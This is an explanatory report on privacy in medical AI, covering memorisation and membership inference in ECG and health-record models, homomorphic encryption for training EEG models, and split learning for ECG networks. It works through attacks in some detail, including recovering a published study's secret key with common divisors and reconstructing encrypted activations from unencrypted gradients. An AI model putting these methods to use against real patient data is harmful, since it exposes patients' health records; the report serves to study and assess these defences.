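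In a *Nature* study from June 2026, Moritz Knolle and others measured the risk for each patient and found that the average can be low even when some patients are at high risk. According to TUM, the attacks failed on much of the data but linked some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty. Ntumba reports that patients from underrepresented groups were more likely to be identified and that larger models put more patients at high risk.

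Patients with unusual records are easier to expose because the model has few similar records to learn from. Removing one of 10,000 patients with the same common heart rhythm barely changes the model, but if only one patient has a particular combination of features, the model's behaviour on that combination may depend heavily on that patient's record. These are also the patients researchers hope to help by training on more data, as in the argument for Foresight.

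Training a model on a patient's records can change its predictions about the same patient's records decades later. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, using two collections of ECGs, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency department records.

For each collection, the researchers trained 200 models, each on the past records of a random half of the patients, so each patient was in the training data of 100 models. They then gave all 200 models the patient's later records, which none had trained on, and compared the predictions of the 100 models that had trained on that patient's past records with those of the other 100. As a check, they also split the models into two groups at random and found no significant differences for any record.

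Dividing the models by whether they had trained on the patient did produce differences. Most were small, but a few predicted probabilities changed by more than 70 percentage points. In the larger ECG collection, which covered 1.8 million patients, the researchers found effects on recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last ECG in the training data. The effects generally became weaker and rarer with time.

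The type of model mattered a great deal. The table shows how often training on a patient's past emergency records significantly changed the predictions.

| Type of model | Past records affected | Later records affected | AUC on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.5% | 2.25% | 0.834 |
| Neural network | 3.6% | 0.12% | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.825 |

A random forest combines many decision trees, and medical researchers often use it for data in tables. Here the neural network predicted as well as the random forest, with far less memorisation. A developer with similar data could reduce the risk considerably just by choosing a neural network instead, though other datasets might give different results.

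Knolle and colleagues explain that membership inference exploits the same changes in prediction on the training records. Their results suggest that an attacker might not need the exact ECG used in training, because another ECG from the same person can carry some of the signal. But it is much easier to detect a difference between two groups of 100 models than to detect membership from the single model an attacker usually has. Suppose training on a patient raised a prediction by half a standard deviation of the normal variation between models. The researchers would see this clearly, but an attacker allowed 1% false positives would catch only about 3% of such patients, if the predictions followed a bell curve.

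The changes can also harm patients directly. A model trained on someone's healthy ECGs may be slower to recognise a heart attack in their latest one, because the trace still looks like the earlier ones. Among the later records where the researchers had detected an effect, models that had trained on the patient were more likely to miss a new condition, but did better than expected when the patient's condition had not changed.

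The number of extra missed diagnoses in the simulation was modest. The researchers had selected for patients with new conditions, and no doctor corrected the models, so the results do not show how often extra diagnoses would be missed in a clinic. But hospitals often use models on the same population that supplied the training data. Knolle and colleagues point to Germany's breast screening programme, whose model was trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now serves.

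De-identification makes the problem harder to fix, because a hospital that wanted to avoid using a model on patients whose data trained it might have no list of those patients. The researchers suggest that membership inference could help find them, though it would take a lot of computing and miss some people. Differential privacy greatly reduced the effect when it covered all of a patient's records together.

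### Models that predict medical histories

Models like Foresight predict the next event in a patient's history, so an attacker could also enter part of someone's history and see whether the model fills in a diagnosis. Two teams have tried this with smaller models of the same kind, trained on MIMIC-IV.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested how often a model called EHRMamba2 included a sensitive infection, substance abuse or certain mental illnesses when continuing a patient's history. They gave it part of the history, with any codes for the sensitive condition removed, generated many possible continuations, and counted how often the condition appeared.

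The researchers looked more closely at cases where the model predicted a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of a patient's continuations. The model never exceeded this threshold when given only basic facts such as age. When given the first 50 codes of each history, it exceeded the threshold for 202 patients in the mental health test. Of those predictions, 72% were correct, but the model found only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis.

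Those correct predictions may come from medical knowledge rather than memorization. In one case, the history included a very low count of one type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In a more suspicious case, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. Nothing else in the history suggested alcohol, but falls and heavy drinking often go together.

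To test whether the model had memorised individual patients, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed a patient's age and ran the model again. If it had memorised one 48-year-old, its prediction should change sharply for a 47-year-old with the same history. In the two examples described in detail, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model was using general patterns. The test is limited because a model could identify someone from a rare sequence of events and ignore their age.

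The team also tried membership inference on 10,000 patients. Patients in the training data scored slightly higher than those who were not, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with more than 1,000 codes per patient. The team tested patients over 85 separately because they are few and easier to identify, and the model made no sensitive predictions above the threshold for them.

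Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, made a more direct comparison. They trained a model on 228,508 patients, kept others out, and took 300 people with depression from each group. They gave the model just enough of each person's history to distinguish it from every other history in the training data. The model predicted depression in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so this test found no sign that it was recalling the training patients' diagnoses.

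The researchers also looked for memorisation that medical knowledge could not explain. They trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's history. Nothing in the history can predict the label, so the model can do better than chance only by remembering the patient.

The AUC for predicting the label was 0.500, which is chance level, for patients outside the training data and 0.549 for training patients, so there was some memorisation, but very little. The team then deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, and it predicted their labels almost perfectly. This shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

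Both studies are reassuring about these models, but neither rules out that a few patients are badly exposed. The depression test covered only 300 training patients. The random-label test covered everyone, and Stibbe and colleagues found few patients whose labels the model reproduced with confidence, but this test measured memorisation of labels, not disclosure of diagnoses. Foresight was also trained on about 250 times as many patients as their model, and neither study shows how memorisation changes at that scale.

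Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher on the EHRMamba2 study, doubts that the attacks requiring the most prior information about a patient matter much in practice. She argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that if an attack requires the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, anyone able to carry it out already has such detailed records that they would have little reason to attack a model for more.

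That is convincing if the attacker has stolen the whole record. But health data are spread across many organisations, so an attacker may have only part of it. A thief who breaks into a laboratory company could get years of blood tests without the diagnoses that followed, and someone who steals ECGs from a watch company may not know which customers have been treated for heart failure. A model trained on hospital records could give these attackers the missing information.

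## Training a model on encrypted brain recordings

With homomorphic encryption, a cloud company can train an EEG model without decrypting the recordings, and the resulting model is encrypted too. Researchers have done this with small models, but it is very slow. In one early EEG experiment, encrypted training took hours, while ordinary training took about a hundredth of a second.

### How a server calculates with numbers it cannot read

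The hospital first generates a pair of keys. The public key turns numbers into ciphertexts (encrypted numbers), and the secret key turns them back. The hospital keeps the secret key and sends the server the ciphertexts, along with extra keys that help with calculations but cannot decrypt anything.

A toy scheme with a single secret key, 1,001, shows how the server can then do arithmetic. To encrypt a small number, the hospital adds a random multiple of 1,001. So 3 might become 3 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,008, and 4 might become 4 + 2 × 1,001 = 2,006. To decrypt, the hospital divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder. If the server adds the two ciphertexts, it gets 7,014, which the hospital decrypts to 7. If the server multiplies them, it gets 10,046,048, which the hospital decrypts to 12. These are the correct sum and product of 3 and 4, and the server did not need the key.

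The toy scheme is easy to break, because an encrypted zero is an exact multiple of the key. Modern schemes add a little random noise to every ciphertext to destroy such patterns. Their security rests on a problem called learning with errors, which is to find a secret from many equations that are each slightly wrong. This seems to be very hard, though it is easy when the equations are exact.

CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, is a noisy scheme designed for real numbers. It multiplies each number m by a large scale factor Δ, so that a ciphertext contains Δm plus some noise e. Multiplying two such numbers gives

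$$(\Delta m_1 + e_1)(\Delta m_2 + e_2) = \Delta^2 m_1 m_2 + \Delta(m_1 e_2 + m_2 e_1) + e_1 e_2$$

The server then divides by Δ to restore the scale. Suppose Δ is 1,000 and the noise is 1. The number 2 becomes 2,001 and 0.3 becomes 301. Their product is 602,301, which the server divides by 1,000 and rounds to 602. This decrypts to 0.602 instead of 0.6. Real scale factors are in the billions or far higher, so the errors are much smaller, but they still grow with each multiplication. Addition introduces much less noise.

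Each multiplication also uses up one of a limited number of levels, and when none are left, the server can't multiply any further. Pirillo and Colombo (2025) explain in *ReBoot* that allowing more levels requires larger ciphertexts, which take more memory and time. The memory and time a calculation needs therefore depend heavily on how many multiplications have to happen one after another. A procedure called bootstrapping restores the levels, but it is slow, and in CKKS it does not remove the accumulated noise.

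CKKS saves a lot of time by packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and adding or multiplying them all at once. A ciphertext with room for 4,096 numbers could hold about 24 seconds of EEG from one electrode, recorded at 174 measurements per second.

### One encrypted training step

The simplest model predicts y by multiplying x by a weight w. Suppose x is 2, the right answer y is 1 and the current weight is 0.3. The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, is 0.1. The gradient is the slope of half the squared error with respect to w, which equals the error times x.

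| Step | Calculation | Value inside the ciphertext | Successive multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.3 × 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Error | 0.6 − 1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Gradient | −0.4 × 2 | −0.8 | 2 |
| Correction | 0.1 × −0.8 | −0.08 | 3 |
| New weight | 0.3 − (−0.08) | 0.38 | 3 |

With the new weight, the model predicts 0.76, which is closer to 1. The values of x, y and w and everything in the third column stay encrypted. The server has access only to the learning rate, the formula, and the numbers of records and steps.

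The learning rate is public, but multiplying by it still uses a level. The hospital can avoid this by also sending an encrypted copy of x that it has already multiplied by 0.1. The server then multiplies −0.4 by 0.2, and the whole step takes two levels. The next step starts from the encrypted 0.38 and uses two more. A ciphertext with eight levels therefore lasts for four steps, while training a neural network often takes thousands.

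### Replacing the activation functions

A neural network applies an activation function between its layers because, without one, several layers could compute no more than a single layer. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A server cannot apply ReLU to an encrypted number because it cannot check whether the number is positive. Another common function, the sigmoid, requires an exponential and a division.

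Homomorphic encryption supports only addition and multiplication, and any formula built from those two operations is a polynomial. Designers therefore replace activation functions with polynomials that behave somewhat like them. Pirillo and Colombo replace ReLU with z² + z, which needs one multiplication.

*Privacy-Preserving Framework for Multi-Institutional Medical Time-Series Analysis via Homomorphic Encryption* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) approximates ReLU with 0.5x + 0.0042x² for inputs between −150 and 150. For an input of 100 it gives 92, close to ReLU's 100, and for −100 it gives −8 instead of 0. For an input of 10 it gives only 5.4. For an input of 1,000, far outside the intended range, it gives 4,700, and errors like that can ruin the training. A polynomial with higher powers could follow ReLU more closely but would use more levels.

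### Detecting seizures and alcoholism from encrypted EEG

In *Privacy Preserving Classification of EEG Data Using Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption* (2021), Popescu, Taca and colleagues trained models on two public EEG datasets. One model detected epileptic seizures in one-second stretches of signal. The other was meant to detect a predisposition to alcoholism, but the labels recorded whether people were already alcoholic.

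Their encryption scheme handled only whole numbers, so the researchers encrypted each number digit by digit. For example, −13.8701 became 13 units, 8 tenths, 7 hundredths and 1 ten-thousandth. To record the sign, they stored each part as a difference between two numbers, one of which was always zero. The units became 0 − 13, with both numbers encrypted. Multiplying two numbers meant multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadrupled the work.

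The researchers also avoided training in small steps. A program usually repeats the steps until the error stops falling, but a server cannot compare encrypted errors to decide when to stop. It also has to keep every number within the range that the encryption can handle, which is difficult if nobody knows how many steps there will be. Popescu and colleagues instead used a model whose best weights come from a formula with a fixed number of operations:

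$$a = (P^T P)^{-1} P^T y$$

Here P is a table with one row per stretch of EEG and one column per feature, y is the list of correct answers, and a is the list of weights. The server can calculate both products, PᵀP and Pᵀy, using only addition and multiplication. The inverse (the −1 in the formula) requires division, which the researchers' encoding does not allow, so they decrypted the two products and did the rest of the training unencrypted.

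They argue that this exposes little, because thousands of recordings have been reduced to a small table of totals. That is reasonable for a single set of totals. But someone who decrypts the totals before and after the hospital adds one recording can subtract one set from the other to get that recording's features, except perhaps their sign.

| | Seizures | Alcoholism |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 9,200 | 10,000 |
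| Features per example | 80 | 128 |
| Unencrypted training | 0.012 seconds | 0.029 seconds |
| Encrypted training, one process | 23.6 hours | 59.7 hours |
| Encrypted training, in parallel | 7.1 hours | 32.3 hours |
| Accuracy, encrypted or not | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of a stronger unencrypted model | 95.9% | 79.1% |

Encryption itself did not reduce accuracy, but it required a simpler model, which was less accurate. The simple model detected 86.6% of seizures, compared with 98.7% for the stronger model, a support vector machine. The simple model's overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that never predicted a seizure would have been right 80% of the time.

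In the alcoholism data, each example was a single moment of signal from 64 electrodes. Combining all the moments in a recording raised accuracy to 79.8%, compared with 96.2% for the stronger model. The paper describes these as results per patient, but the percentages are consistent with a count of 600 recordings, not of the 20 people in the test set.

The researchers had also cut each second of the seizure data from 178 measurements to 40 to save time. They acknowledge that this may distort the signal, which contains frequencies of up to 40 Hz and so needs at least 80 measurements per second. They had kept 35 digits per number to be safe, but cutting this to 21 reduced the seizure training from 7.1 to 2.4 hours with no loss of accuracy.

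A single hospital would gain nothing by outsourcing this calculation, since it could train the model itself in less time than it would take to encrypt the data. The method makes more sense for several hospitals that want a joint model, but even they could do it with far less computation. The totals for all the hospitals are the sum of each hospital's own, so each hospital could calculate its totals from unencrypted data and encrypt only the totals. The server would then only have to add them.

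### Recovering the study's secret key

The 2021 study used a noise-free scheme that, like the toy example, adds a random multiple of the secret key to each number. Popescu and colleagues print an encrypted version of −13.8701, made with a short key for readability.

| Place | First number in the pair | Second number in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 19,214,182,057 | 24,703,948,372 |
| Tenths | 8,234,649,453 | 19,214,182,065 |
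| Hundredths | 13,724,415,755 | 8,234,649,460 |
| Ten-thousandths | 5,489,766,302 | 10,979,532,605 |

The numbers in the first column are encrypted zeros. They are exactly 7, 3, 5 and 2 times the secret key, 2,744,883,151. Dividing the numbers in the second column by the key leaves remainders of 13, 8, 7 and 1, the digits of the original number.

An attacker would not know which number in each pair was the zero, but two pairs allow only four combinations, and normally only the two zeros share a huge common divisor. A longer key, such as the 256-bit one used in the experiments, is no safer, because Euclid's method for finding common divisors is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Some information is visible without a key. The encoding skips digits that are zero, so anyone can see that the original number has a zero in the thousandths place.

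A cloud operator with these files could have decrypted every recording. The study still shows that this kind of training can be reduced mostly to additions and multiplications without losing accuracy. Its running times are a poor guide to how long training would take under a secure scheme. Popescu and colleagues designed the encoding to work with other encryption schemes, but with a noisy one they would also have had to manage noise and levels.

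### Encrypted neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Pirillo and Colombo used CKKS to train small neural networks on the server without help from the data owner. Much of the work goes into bootstrapping. Their smallest network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, uses 24 levels, up to eight for a training step and 16 for bootstrapping.

ReBoot also gives each layer its own small classifier, and the layer learns from that classifier's error. Ordinarily, training passes the error backwards through every layer, which adds successive multiplications at each one. For the researchers' largest network, with three hidden layers, the change lowers the number of successive multiplications from 16 to 13. A network with ten hidden layers would need 22 fewer.

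The smallest network reached the same training accuracy on images of handwritten digits with and without encryption. The encrypted runs were so slow that Pirillo and Colombo did the rest of their accuracy tests unencrypted. Those tests included two small tables of medical data, on breast cancer and heart disease, but no EEG recordings.

Lu and colleagues worked with data more like EEG, measurements taken from intensive care patients over time. One task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using 39 variables recorded hourly for 48 hours. Another was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure, using minute-by-minute blood pressure, heart rate and breathing. The models were recurrent neural networks, which read a series one step at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier steps.

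The framework is for several hospitals and a researcher who wants the finished model. Each party holds a share of the secret key, and decrypting anything requires every share. This protects a hospital's data even if all the other parties pool their secrets, provided they all follow the protocol.

The shared key also lets the hospitals avoid bootstrapping. When a ciphertext runs out of levels, they add large random numbers to hide its contents, decrypt the disguised result together and encrypt it again. They then subtract the random numbers while the result is encrypted. The hospitals must therefore stay online during training, but they can use much smaller ciphertexts.

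| | ReBoot | Time-series framework |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Up to three hidden layers, of 128, 64 and 32 units | Recurrent layers of 31 units or fewer |
| Largest training set | 60,000 images of 14 × 14 pixels | 12,000 patients |
| Memory of each computer | 384 GB | 32 GB |
| Size of one ciphertext (estimate) | Up to 60 MB, for 65,536 numbers | 0.4 MB, for 4,096 numbers |
| Speed | Up to 8.8 times faster than earlier encrypted training | About one minute per batch of 250 patients |
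| Accuracy | Similar to unencrypted training | Similar or slightly better |

The ciphertext sizes follow from the encryption settings that the two papers report. The contents of the 60 MB ciphertext would take about 0.25 MB if stored as ordinary four-byte numbers.

The hospital-death task had 8,000 training patients, split into 32 batches, and the model needed about 28 passes through them. At a minute per batch, training would take about 15 hours. The network is also tiny, with perhaps 10,000 parameters, compared with 4.4 million in the Stanford ECG network described earlier.

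On the hospital-death task, the framework's model reached an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.840 for an ordinary recurrent network trained on the same data in one place. Lu and colleagues think the simple polynomials caused the improvement by stopping the network from fitting errors and gaps in the data. They also found that more accurate activation functions did about as well with a standard method of preventing overfitting. Encryption did not cause the improvement, and anyone could use the same polynomials without it.

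Nearly all of the framework's accuracy results come from unencrypted simulations of the encrypted calculation. The researchers justified this with a test in which adding encryption noise changed the AUC only in the sixth decimal place. The test is good evidence that the noise has little effect, but the encrypted system itself has completed far less training than the results tables might suggest.

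The gain from joint training was larger. When the researchers split the same patients between two simulated hospitals and trained a separate model at each, the AUCs were 0.825 and 0.830. For drops in blood pressure, they were 0.757 and 0.766, compared with 0.852 for the joint model. Hospitals with little data of their own might well accept 15 hours of training to get that improvement.

### Using a finished model is much cheaper

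Most research on homomorphic encryption and neural networks concerns using an already trained model. The server runs each recording through the network once and does not update any weights, so noise and used levels do not accumulate across training steps. If the server owns the model, the weights can also stay unencrypted.

In the 2021 study, the seizure model took 0.012 seconds to classify an encrypted stretch of EEG, while training took hours. The exact times are unreliable because the encryption was insecure, but training also takes longer than classification in secure schemes, for the same reason. Zeng and colleagues use encryption in a similar setting in TopoCryptoEEG, a system that recognises users by their brainwaves.

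Running a trained model on encrypted data would suit the company discussed earlier that keeps its ECG model on its own servers. A customer's watch could send an encrypted heart trace and receive an encrypted diagnosis, so the company would not see the trace and the customer would not get the model.

Accuracy can still drop when designers simplify an existing network to make it fast enough. Lu and colleagues describe an encrypted speaker-recognition system in which the right person was among the top five candidates 78% of the time, down from 93% without encryption. If a model was trained on readable recordings held in one place, encrypting later patients' data also does not protect the people in the training set.

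### Secret sharing and protected hardware

Secret sharing splits each number between servers that belong to different organisations. To share the number 2, a hospital could send 7 to one server and −5 to another. To share 1, it could send 4 and −3. Each server adds the numbers it holds, which gives 11 and −8. These add up to 3, the sum of the original numbers. Real systems choose the shares so that one server's share alone reveals nothing.

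Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange disguised messages. But the servers avoid the huge ciphertexts of homomorphic encryption. They can also compare numbers using special protocols, which lets them use ReLU itself. Sun and colleagues cite SecureNN, a 2019 system that trains neural networks across three servers.

The main weakness of secret sharing is that servers can read everything if they combine their shares. Two separately owned cloud companies might be trustworthy enough, but two branches of one company would not be. Lu and colleagues also point out that communication grows with the number of parties, and that most secret-sharing systems for recurrent networks involve only two or a few. Their own framework borrows from secret sharing, using random numbers as shares to hide a value while the hospitals refresh it.

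With protected hardware, the processor decrypts the recordings inside a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending any data, the hospital can get a signed statement from the chip showing which program is running. Training runs at close to normal speed with ordinary activation functions, so this is the most practical of the three approaches for a large network.

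But the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, for instance by timing operations or tracking which parts of memory the program uses. Homomorphic encryption avoids this risk because the server never has the readable data.

### A new attack on the mathematics behind CKKS

Pirillo and Colombo describe homomorphic encryption as safe against quantum computers. That looked reasonable in 2025, but a result from November 2026 has made it less certain.

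CKKS relies on Ring-LWE, a version of learning with errors whose equations have extra algebraic structure that speeds up calculation. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered with AI, that exploits this structure. For a fixed number of structured components, its running time grows roughly as n raised to the power of log n, where n measures the size of each component. This is far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is still impractical.

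The attack poses no immediate danger to EEG data because it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of cryptographers, studied the attack against the new US encryption standards, which use related mathematics. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1,000 operations, but it expects the attack to improve.

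Those estimates do not cover homomorphic encryption, which may be more exposed to improvements in the attack. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that n ranges from 256 to 1,024 in the standards and that the attack has an advantage only when n is extremely large. The time-series framework uses an n of 8,192, and ReBoot uses up to 131,072. Increasing n makes CKKS more secure, while the main standards keep n fixed and add components instead. A better version of the attack might therefore threaten CKKS first, though nobody has shown that it would.

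Goldwasser stresses that the attack does not weaken schemes without the extra structure (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but CIRG agrees with her on this point. Switching to schemes without that structure would make encrypted training even slower. The other weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December are unrelated to these results.

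For health data, the risk is that someone copies the encrypted files now and decrypts them decades later. A hospital can switch to stronger encryption for new recordings, but it cannot recall the files it has already sent to a cloud company.

### What the decrypted model can reveal

When training ends, someone usually decrypts the model. In the time-series framework, the researcher does this. Homomorphic encryption hides the calculation but is meant to produce the same model as unencrypted training, so the model memorises just as much about the patients in its training data. In the 2021 study, the encrypted and unencrypted models gave the same predictions, so a membership inference attack that used those predictions would work equally well on both.

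Lu and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks are more vulnerable to membership inference than other common types. Their framework protects each hospital's records from the researcher during training, but then gives the researcher the parameters of a recurrent network. The researcher may therefore still be able to infer that a patient with unusual records was in the training data.

The parties could instead leave the model encrypted and decrypt only its predictions. This would keep the parameters secret, but the hospitals would have to cooperate on every prediction. It also would not stop membership inference, because some attacks need only the predictions. To limit what the predictions reveal about any one patient, the hospitals would have to change the training, for example by adding differential privacy.

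## Splitting an ECG model between hospital and server

In split learning, a hospital runs the first layers of a neural network and sends their output to an outside server, which runs the rest. Otkrist Gupta and Ramesh Raskar introduced the method in 2018 and expected that a server would struggle to reconstruct the original data from that output. For heartbeat data, reconstruction turned out to be easier than they expected. Researchers then encrypted the output, but soon found that the server could still recover it from other numbers the hospital sent.

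### Which layers run where

ECG networks often begin with one-dimensional convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the signal. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the measurements underneath and adds the results. If the signal is 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 and the filter is 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, the output is 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. The spike is lower and wider but still peaks at the same moment.

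In plain split learning, the hospital runs the convolutional layers and sends their output values, called activations, to the server. It also sends each heartbeat's label, the correct diagnosis. The server finishes the calculation, measures the error and works backwards through its own layers. It then sends back the gradient for each activation, which the hospital needs to correct its layers.

The U-shaped version keeps the labels at the hospital. The server sends the output of its layers back to the hospital, which runs the last step, compares the predictions with the labels and starts the backward pass.

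### How much the activations look like the ECG

Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested the plain version in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models for Privacy Preserving Training?* They used 26,490 single heartbeats of five types, each 128 measurements long, from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database. The network was 98.9% accurate whether or not it was split. That probably overstates its accuracy on new patients, because the researchers seem to have divided the data by heartbeat, which would put the same people's beats in both the training and test sets.

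The researchers assumed an honest-but-curious server and compared the activations with the original heartbeats in three ways. First, they plotted them. The network had 16 filters, each producing its own output channel, and some channels looked very much like the heartbeat.

They then calculated the distance correlation, which is 0 for two unrelated signals and 1 for signals that depend on each other completely. The most revealing channel averaged 0.89 over 10,000 heartbeats. The third measure, dynamic time warping, stretches and squeezes two signals in time until they line up as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. A perfect match scores 0, and the closest channel scored 2.70.

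These numbers would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as the correlation between one person's activations and someone else's heartbeat. That correlation might also be strong, because the researchers had centred every heartbeat on its main spike. The study does not separate the shape that all heartbeats share from the details that identify a patient. However, a real attacker could go beyond comparing curves and train a network to rebuild heartbeats from activations, or to recognise people from the activations directly.

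Abuadbba and colleagues tried two defences. Adding convolutional layers at the hospital, up to eight, lowered the highest distance correlation only from 0.89 to 0.69. It also reduced accuracy and gave the hospital more work, which split learning is supposed to avoid.

The other defence added random noise to the activations under differential privacy. With an epsilon of 1, the strictest setting tested, the noise hid the heartbeat in every channel, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to 50%. A model that gave the same answer for every heartbeat would have scored about 23%, so the noise removed most of the benefit of training.

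### Encrypting the activations

In *Split Ways*, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) instead encrypted the activations with CKKS, the homomorphic encryption scheme described in the previous section. They chose the U-shaped version and gave the server just one layer, which turns 256 activations into five scores, one for each type of heartbeat.

Before training, the hospital generates the keys, and the two sides agree on settings such as the learning rate. They then repeat these steps for each batch of four heartbeats:

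1. The hospital runs the heartbeats through two convolutional layers, encrypts the activations and sends them to the server.
2. The server multiplies the encrypted activations by its own unencrypted weights and returns the encrypted scores.
3. The hospital decrypts the scores, turns them into probabilities and compares them with the labels.
4. The hospital sends the server two sets of gradients without encrypting them. The output gradients show how the error depends on the scores, and the weight gradients show how it depends on the server's weights.
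5. The server updates its weights and sends back the gradients for the activations.
6. The hospital updates its convolutional layers.

This avoids most of what makes fully encrypted training slow. The hospital runs the activation functions on unencrypted numbers, so nobody has to replace those functions with polynomials. Each encrypted value goes through only one multiplication before the hospital decrypts it, so the server never needs bootstrapping. In ReBoot's smallest network, a value can go through up to eight multiplications per training step.

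The researchers trained on half of the same 26,490 heartbeats and tested on the other half. They tried five encryption settings. In the table, n sets the size of a ciphertext, which can hold n/2 numbers. The prime sizes limit how many multiplications can be done on a ciphertext, and Δ is the scale factor. Time and data are given per pass through the training set, and training took ten passes.

| n | Prime sizes (bits) | Δ | Time per pass | Data per pass | Accuracy |
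|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | – | – | 8.6 seconds | 33 MB | 88.06% |
| 8,192 | 60, 40, 40, 60 | 2^40 | 14.0 hours | 37.84 TB | 85.31% |
| 8,192 | 40, 21, 21, 40 | 2^21 | 13.6 hours | 22.42 TB | 80.63% |
| 4,096 | 40, 20, 20 | 2^21 | 4.2 hours | 4.49 TB | 85.41% |
| 4,096 | 40, 20, 40 | 2^20 | 5.0 hours | 4.57 TB | 80.78% |
| 2,048 | 18, 18, 18 | 2^16 | 1.4 hours | 0.58 TB | 22.65% |

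The researchers report the amount of data in "Tb" without defining the unit. Without encryption, the activations and their gradients come to about 27 megabytes per pass at four bytes per number. That is close to the 33 "Mb" they report, so the figures are probably in bytes rather than bits.

The researchers give the loss of accuracy as 2.65% in the abstract. This figure is in percentage points, as accuracy fell from 88.06% to 85.41%. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 3.0% and the number of errors rose by 22%.

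The comparison is imperfect because the 85.41% is the best of five results on the test data. Accuracy also did not rise consistently with n, and a larger n sometimes did worse. The server used a simpler method of updating its weights in the encrypted runs, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. With the smallest setting, training failed completely. The resulting accuracy of 22.65% is what a model would score by assigning every heartbeat to the same type, if that type were one of the four most common, each of which had 3,000 of the 13,245 test heartbeats.

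To keep the encrypted part small, the researchers removed a layer from the 2020 network and halved the number of activations. They also trained for 10 passes instead of 400. Together, these changes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 88.06% before any encryption, four times the loss they attribute to encryption.

*Love or Hate?* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, also tested the protocol on full ten-second, twelve-lead ECGs from PTB-XL, a public collection from 18,885 patients. Accuracy fell from 67.68% to 65.42% with the most accurate setting, which took 20 hours per pass, or more than eight days for all ten passes. Another setting reached 65.33% and took about two hours per pass. The starting accuracy is too low for clinical use, so these results mainly show that the method can run on such data.

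### What the hospital must compute

The hospital does nearly all the work in this design. It has to run its convolutional layers forwards and backwards, encrypt and decrypt every batch, and stay online throughout. Based on the layer sizes, the forward pass takes about 55,000 multiplications per heartbeat at the hospital and 1,280 at the server, which is about 2% of the total. Splitting the model this way increased the training time from 48 seconds on one computer to about 42 hours.

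Those 42 hours also exclude network delays, because the researchers ran the hospital and server sides on one machine. Sending the 4.49 terabytes for each pass over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about ten hours, more than twice as long as the calculations.

This first version was slower than the time-series framework in the previous section, which encrypted all of training, even though encrypting only the boundary should take less computation. It took about 1.1 seconds per heartbeat, while the framework took about a quarter of a second per patient. The hardware and tasks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how the numbers were packed. In *A More Secure Split* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023), the team began putting several numbers into each ciphertext, which reduced the data by up to 13 times. Even then, a ciphertext with room for 2,048 numbers held only four.

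As with the encrypted EEG training, a single hospital would do better to train the network itself. Split learning makes more sense when several hospitals want a joint model or when the server's part of the network is too large for a hospital to run. The 2023 protocol supports neither case because the server has only one small layer and, as Khan and colleagues explain, adding more hospitals would require a different kind of encryption that works with several keys.

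### Recovering the activations from the gradients

The bigger problem is step 4, where the hospital sends the server two sets of unencrypted gradients. For a single heartbeat, each weight gradient is an activation multiplied by an output gradient. If the activation is 0.8 and the output gradient is −0.5, the weight gradient is −0.4. The server can divide −0.4 by −0.5 to get 0.8, the activation that the hospital had encrypted.

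For a batch, the relationship is

$$G = D^{T} A$$

where A holds the activations, with one row per heartbeat, D holds the output gradients and G holds the weight gradients. The server knows G and D and wants A. Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023), in *Split Without a Leak*, pointed out this flaw in their own earlier protocol. They had the server ask for batches of five heartbeats, which makes D a square matrix, and then invert it. Several stretches of the recovered activations closely resembled the original heartbeats.

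The server would not need to change the batch size, which was four heartbeats in the original experiments. For each activation, G gives five equations, one per score. The probabilities add up to 1, so the five output gradients for a heartbeat add up to 0, and one equation is redundant. The remaining four are normally just enough to find that activation's value in each of the four heartbeats. A batch of five would have one unknown too many for an exact solution.

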